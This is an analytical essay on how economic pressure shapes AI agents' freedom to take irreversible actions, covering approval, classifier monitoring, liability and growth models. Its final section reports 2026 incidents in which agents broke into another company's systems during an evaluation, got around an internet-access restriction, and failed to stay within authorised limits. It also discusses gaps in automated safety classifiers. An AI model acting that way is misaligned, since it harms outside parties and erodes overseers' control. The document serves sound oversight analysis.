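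Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an extreme version, in which an agent has no mentor, and its actions can gain only a limited amount but lose an unlimited amount. The agent can also do nothing, which always gives zero. They prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts the first time, whatever the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. An agent that acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones has an average loss per step that shrinks towards zero, compared with the best possible choices. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would help, so the sensible choice is always to do nothing.

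This supports a flat ban on some actions, at least until someone can put a limit on the loss. It also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is true when the desk can postpone a purchase but not when a patient has run out of medicine.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model, and each lets it place one standard order a day with a one in 1,000 chance of error. If the errors are independent, about one order a day is wrong, and a supplier can easily take it back. If the errors all come from one shared fault, there may be none for years and then 1,000 on the same day. The average number of errors is the same, but the supplier may refuse 1,000 returns at once. Each error then costs much more than any firm could have learned from its own records.

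A shared fault also makes clean audits less informative. A thousand correct drafts show little about a fault that appears only when a supplier changes its date format. The audits can't show how the agent will behave if someone tries to deceive it, for example with a false part number in a catalogue.

The same problem affects an AI reviewer. Suppose the agent gets 10% of drafts wrong and the reviewer misses one error in ten. If their errors are independent, 1% of drafts pass review with an error. But if half of the agent's errors come from a misreading that the reviewer shares, at least 5% do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore bases an agent's freedom partly on whether someone has measured how independent the checker's errors are from the agent's. A buyer with the drawing in front of her may be slower than a second copy of the model, but she is less likely to misread it the way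 the agent did.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

A firm that applies the rule will count its own losses, but Lijo notes that someone else often bears the cost of an error that gets through. Suppose a pharmacy's agent answers questions about medicines and gives harmful advice once in 1,000 answers. If the pharmacy expects to pay $800 in compensation each time, an unreviewed answer costs it 80 cents on average, so it won't pay $15 for a review. But if the patient loses $50,000 each time, the average harm is $50 an answer, and a $15 review is well worth paying for.

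The pharmacy could include the patient's loss in the formula, but that wouldn't give it the right to take the risk on her behalf. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) weighs the benefits of acting, asking and staying silent against their drawbacks, but rules out any outside action unless the agent is known to be authorised to take it. The agent may still ask for permission. The cost rule should likewise apply only to actions the firm is entitled to take, and L should include everyone else's losses from those actions. A firm that pays only $800 for a $50,000 mistake has little financial reason to count the rest.

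## Judging how strongly economic pressure favours irreversible action

A firm that pays for only part of the harm its agent does will set the agent's limits too loosely, and competition may push it to loosen them further. The evidence on this pressure includes what people already let agents do and a model of how much the economy would gain from autonomous AI, but neither directly measures the value of irreversible actions.

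### One action in 125

In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, published in February 2026, 0.8% appeared irreversible. That share is a poor measure of how much of agents' value depends on irreversible actions. Suppose agents do 100 jobs of 125 actions each, and 100 of the 12,500 actions are irreversible, which is also 0.8%. If every job ends with one, such as sending a finished report to a client, an agent can't complete any of the jobs without an irreversible action. If two of the jobs are instead mailing campaigns that send 50 emails each, those emails account for all 100 irreversible actions, and the other 98 jobs need none.

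Anthropic also had to judge each action separately, because it could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same job. Judging actions this way can miss harm that comes from a combination of them. Suppose two agents are clearing disk space at the same time. One deletes a folder because there is a backup, and the other deletes the backup because the folder still exists. Each deletion looks recoverable on its own, but together they destroy the only two copies.

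The figure of 73% for actions with a person involved is an upper bound, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes found a person where there was none. Anthropic's check found that Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step is impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

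Data from Claude Code supports the second explanation. New users let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on how small the rise in interruptions was.

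Interrupting an agent helps only if someone can still undo what it has done, so relying on interruption suits code much better than payments or emails to customers. The rise in automatic approval therefore shows that people want to be asked for approval less often, but it doesn't show that they want agents to take irreversible actions.

### Automatic checks replace approval

Anthropic later announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, from 14 August, new sessions for individuals and small teams would start in a mode that doesn't ask the user before each action. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. In October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

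Users were already accepting 97% of Claude Code's requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. Business customers who adopted the new mode produced about 25% more pull requests. This is one of the few measures of how much approval slows work in practice, but more productive teams may also have adopted the mode sooner. Extra code also leads to a much smaller increase in releases, as Demirer and colleagues found.

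Anthropic also tested how much protection the approvals had given. It had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling the testers what it was measuring. In each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

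If the testers had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, the number caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. But Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were working on a practice project, so they had less to lose than programmers have with their own code. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in the new mode. That comparison is also imperfect, because users chose their own mode and the sample contained only flagged sessions.

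The test was about approving one routine-looking command after another, which is very different from a lawyer reading a single contract. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work. Some may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but the gap suggests that people read plans more carefully. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* recommends approving a whole plan for this reason. A plan can't cover everything the agent will meet, though, so an unplanned irreversible step still needs its own check.

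In this case, commercial pressure led Anthropic to remove most of the routine approvals, but it still checks for irreversible actions, which is largely why the classifier exists. The classifier still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### More tools that act

People are also installing more tools that let agents change things. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 publicly available tools between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something outside the agent, rather than only reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, largely because of those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

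Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations, and a typical one edited files. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools mostly did less risky parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

These figures do not show how often agents act irreversibly, because Stein did not grade the tools by whether anyone could undo their effects. Editing a file that has a saved earlier version counts as an action, and so does transferring cryptocurrency. A browser tool can use the same kind of click to turn a page or confirm a purchase. Downloads are also only a rough guide to use, because Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the software packages containing the tools and counted each download of a package as one use of every tool in it.

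Payments are the clearest sign of a move towards irreversible action, but payment tools seem to have grown only about as fast as tools overall. The number of packages that let an agent make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, while the total number of tools grew about 36-fold over roughly the same period.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes installing it on live systems and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in this work can reach customers, so it is closer to irreversible action than writing code is, although monitoring alone doesn't change the system.

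Over the same months, the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Claude estimated these values by comparing each task with freelance job postings, so they are rough. Value rose more for building something new (about 43%), which a programmer can usually discard, than for operating software (about 34%), which involves more access to live systems.

Users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This division can leave an irreversible choice to the agent without anyone intending it. If a user asks Claude to clean up a database, Claude may decide whether to archive the old records or delete them.

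### A Tool World and an Agent World

RAND, an American research organisation, has published the most direct estimate of what the whole economy might gain from autonomous AI. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared two extreme scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In the "Tool World", AI only assists people. In the "Agent World", it can replace them and multiply. The two worlds produce output as follows:

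Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Here Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers one agent is worth, which ranges from 1 to 10. Firms can increase N by investing in computers, but H grows only as fast as the population.

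AI also affects technology, A, which improves as researchers find new ideas. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. In the Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In the Agent World, AI agents become researchers. Later in the period, cheaper computing can make the number of agents grow faster than investment in computers.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs. The Agent World grew by an average of 5.8% a year and the Tool World by 2.0%, a gap of 3.8 percentage points; the median gap was 2.6 points. By 2045, the Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World's, but a few extreme runs raised that average. An economy growing at the Agent World's median rate of 4.6% would be about 1.65 times as large after 20 years as one growing at 2.0%. The Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, mainly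 because the agents were inefficient and had too little computing power.

Sytsma presents the two worlds as boundaries, not predictions. He assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, so his model leaves out the harm their mistakes could cause. He did calculate that the Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for its slower growth, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He considers this a relatively modest threshold, since a catastrophe could cost far more. But the calculation stops in 2045, and the gap between the two worlds might keep growing after that.

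Much of the gap also comes from how the model defines a tool. The model makes growth in the Tool World depend on the human population, and AI helps ordinary workers there only through new ideas from research. By 2045, the Tool World's output is just 3% higher than without AI. But Zeinali and colleagues found that experts with AI worked about 1.3 times as fast on office tasks. If every worker gained that much, the Tool World formula would give about 19% more output, even without extra capital. If drafts made every worker 5.6 times as fast, like the buyers at the hypothetical purchasing desk, output would roughly triple. A whole economy is very unlikely to gain that much from drafts, but the formula leaves out even the smaller gain.

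The model is also about replacing human labour, which is different from acting irreversibly. An agent that drafts contracts for a lawyer to sign fits neither of the model's worlds, because it does the work of several people but isn't fully autonomous. If people had to check all of its work, the number of useful agents would again depend on the number of people, and the need for approval could eventually limit growth, much as in the Tool World. If people had to check only irreversible steps, the limit would depend on how many such steps each job needs, which the model doesn't include.

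Most of the largest gains come from research. In runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, the Agent World grew only slightly faster than the Tool World. Where they made up at least 90%, its annual growth rate was more than 30 percentage points higher by 2045. Agents can do much of the research on mathematics and software without irreversible steps, but laboratory work uses up materials and often needs approval. We don't know how much of each kind of research the gains require, so we can't tell how much of them would remain under a rule against irreversible actions.

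The size of the gap also depends heavily on how many agents a given amount of computing can support. Sytsma calls the evidence for this number highly speculative, and the top of his range is 1,000 times the bottom. The model is a good reason to expect strong pressure to automate work if agents become as capable as people, but it is only weak evidence about irreversible actions.

### The pressure on one firm

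A purchasing manager may have to compete with a rival that has lower costs. At $40 an hour, her desk spends $2,400 a week on buyers' time if they do everything by hand, about $427 if they check every order the agent drafts, and about $43 if the agent places the standard orders alone. Refusing to use an agent therefore costs a firm about $1,973 a week more than using one for drafts, while checking standard orders costs only about $384 more than letting the agent place them alone, plus up to $180 for late deliveries.

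If the desk buys $80,000 of parts a week, those checks and delays add about 0.7% to its costs. A manufacturer with a healthy profit margin would hardly notice. A wholesaler that makes only 1% profit on reselling the parts would lose most of it, which would give its manager a strong reason to drop the checks. These figures leave out the wrong orders that the checks prevent, which could cost more than the checks do. The pressure on a firm therefore depends on its profit margin, how quickly mistakes show up in its costs, and the buyers' time.

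### What holds firms back

Researchers have mostly measured unreliability among the forces that hold firms back. Among the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. Practitioners were also asked to choose the biggest challenge in developing agents, and 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access, accepting less capable agents in return for more control. One agent, for example, could write a bug report for an engineer but could not change the live system.

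An agent can send an irreversible payment in one step or spend a hundred steps making reversible edits to a private file, so limiting its steps does not limit its irreversible actions. Firms may also restrain agents less as the agents improve. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If firms keep people involved mainly because agents make mistakes, they will probably involve people less as mistakes become rarer.

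The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect restraint to last longer. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that firms will avoid poorly controlled AI because it makes too many mistakes to be good business. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, summarises their view that people and organisations will keep most control, and that controlling AI will be a growing part of people's jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply this argument to "superintelligent" AI, a concept they regard as incoherent in its usual form.

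The argument that market incentives favour safety is strongest where a firm has to pay for the harm it causes. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), these incentives can favour safety in industries such as aviation and self-driving cars, because it is clear who caused an accident and who is liable. It contrasts these industries with social media, where this isn't clear. Cruise is an example from self-driving cars, since it lost its driverless permits within weeks of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian. A pharmacy's agent that gives bad advice may be closer to social media, because a patient who gets worse may never connect it with the advice.

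Firms can also keep control without asking a person to approve anything. For example, a business might reasonably prefer Claude Code's classifier to an employee who accepts 97% of requests. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that firms will avoid uncontrolled agents, people may still have less say over individual actions.

Liability has had visible effects in individual cases, such as Air Canada's payment to Moffatt, but those cases don't show how much liability changes what firms let agents do. The effect of insurance is even less certain. An insurer that charged more for agents that make payments without review would give firms a reason to keep the review. If the premium were the same either way, insurance could encourage firms to drop the review, because the insurer would pay for most of the mistakes. There is little public evidence of either effect so far.

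The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee and stop them, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, so it is too early to measure their effect. Governments can also relax oversight rules when they expect a benefit, as Utah did for prescription renewals. Anthropic argues against any law that requires approval of every action, because it would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company has a commercial interest in that position, but its test of 1,053 people supports the position for long series of routine commands.

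AI developers slowed down several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

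These pauses are evidence of restraint, because both companies gave up time in a very competitive market. But they acted only after something had gone wrong, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the delays cost them. The pauses also applied mainly to training, testing and new releases, so they show little about how much freedom customers give the agents they already have. Anthropic announced its pause in the same month that it stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each action.
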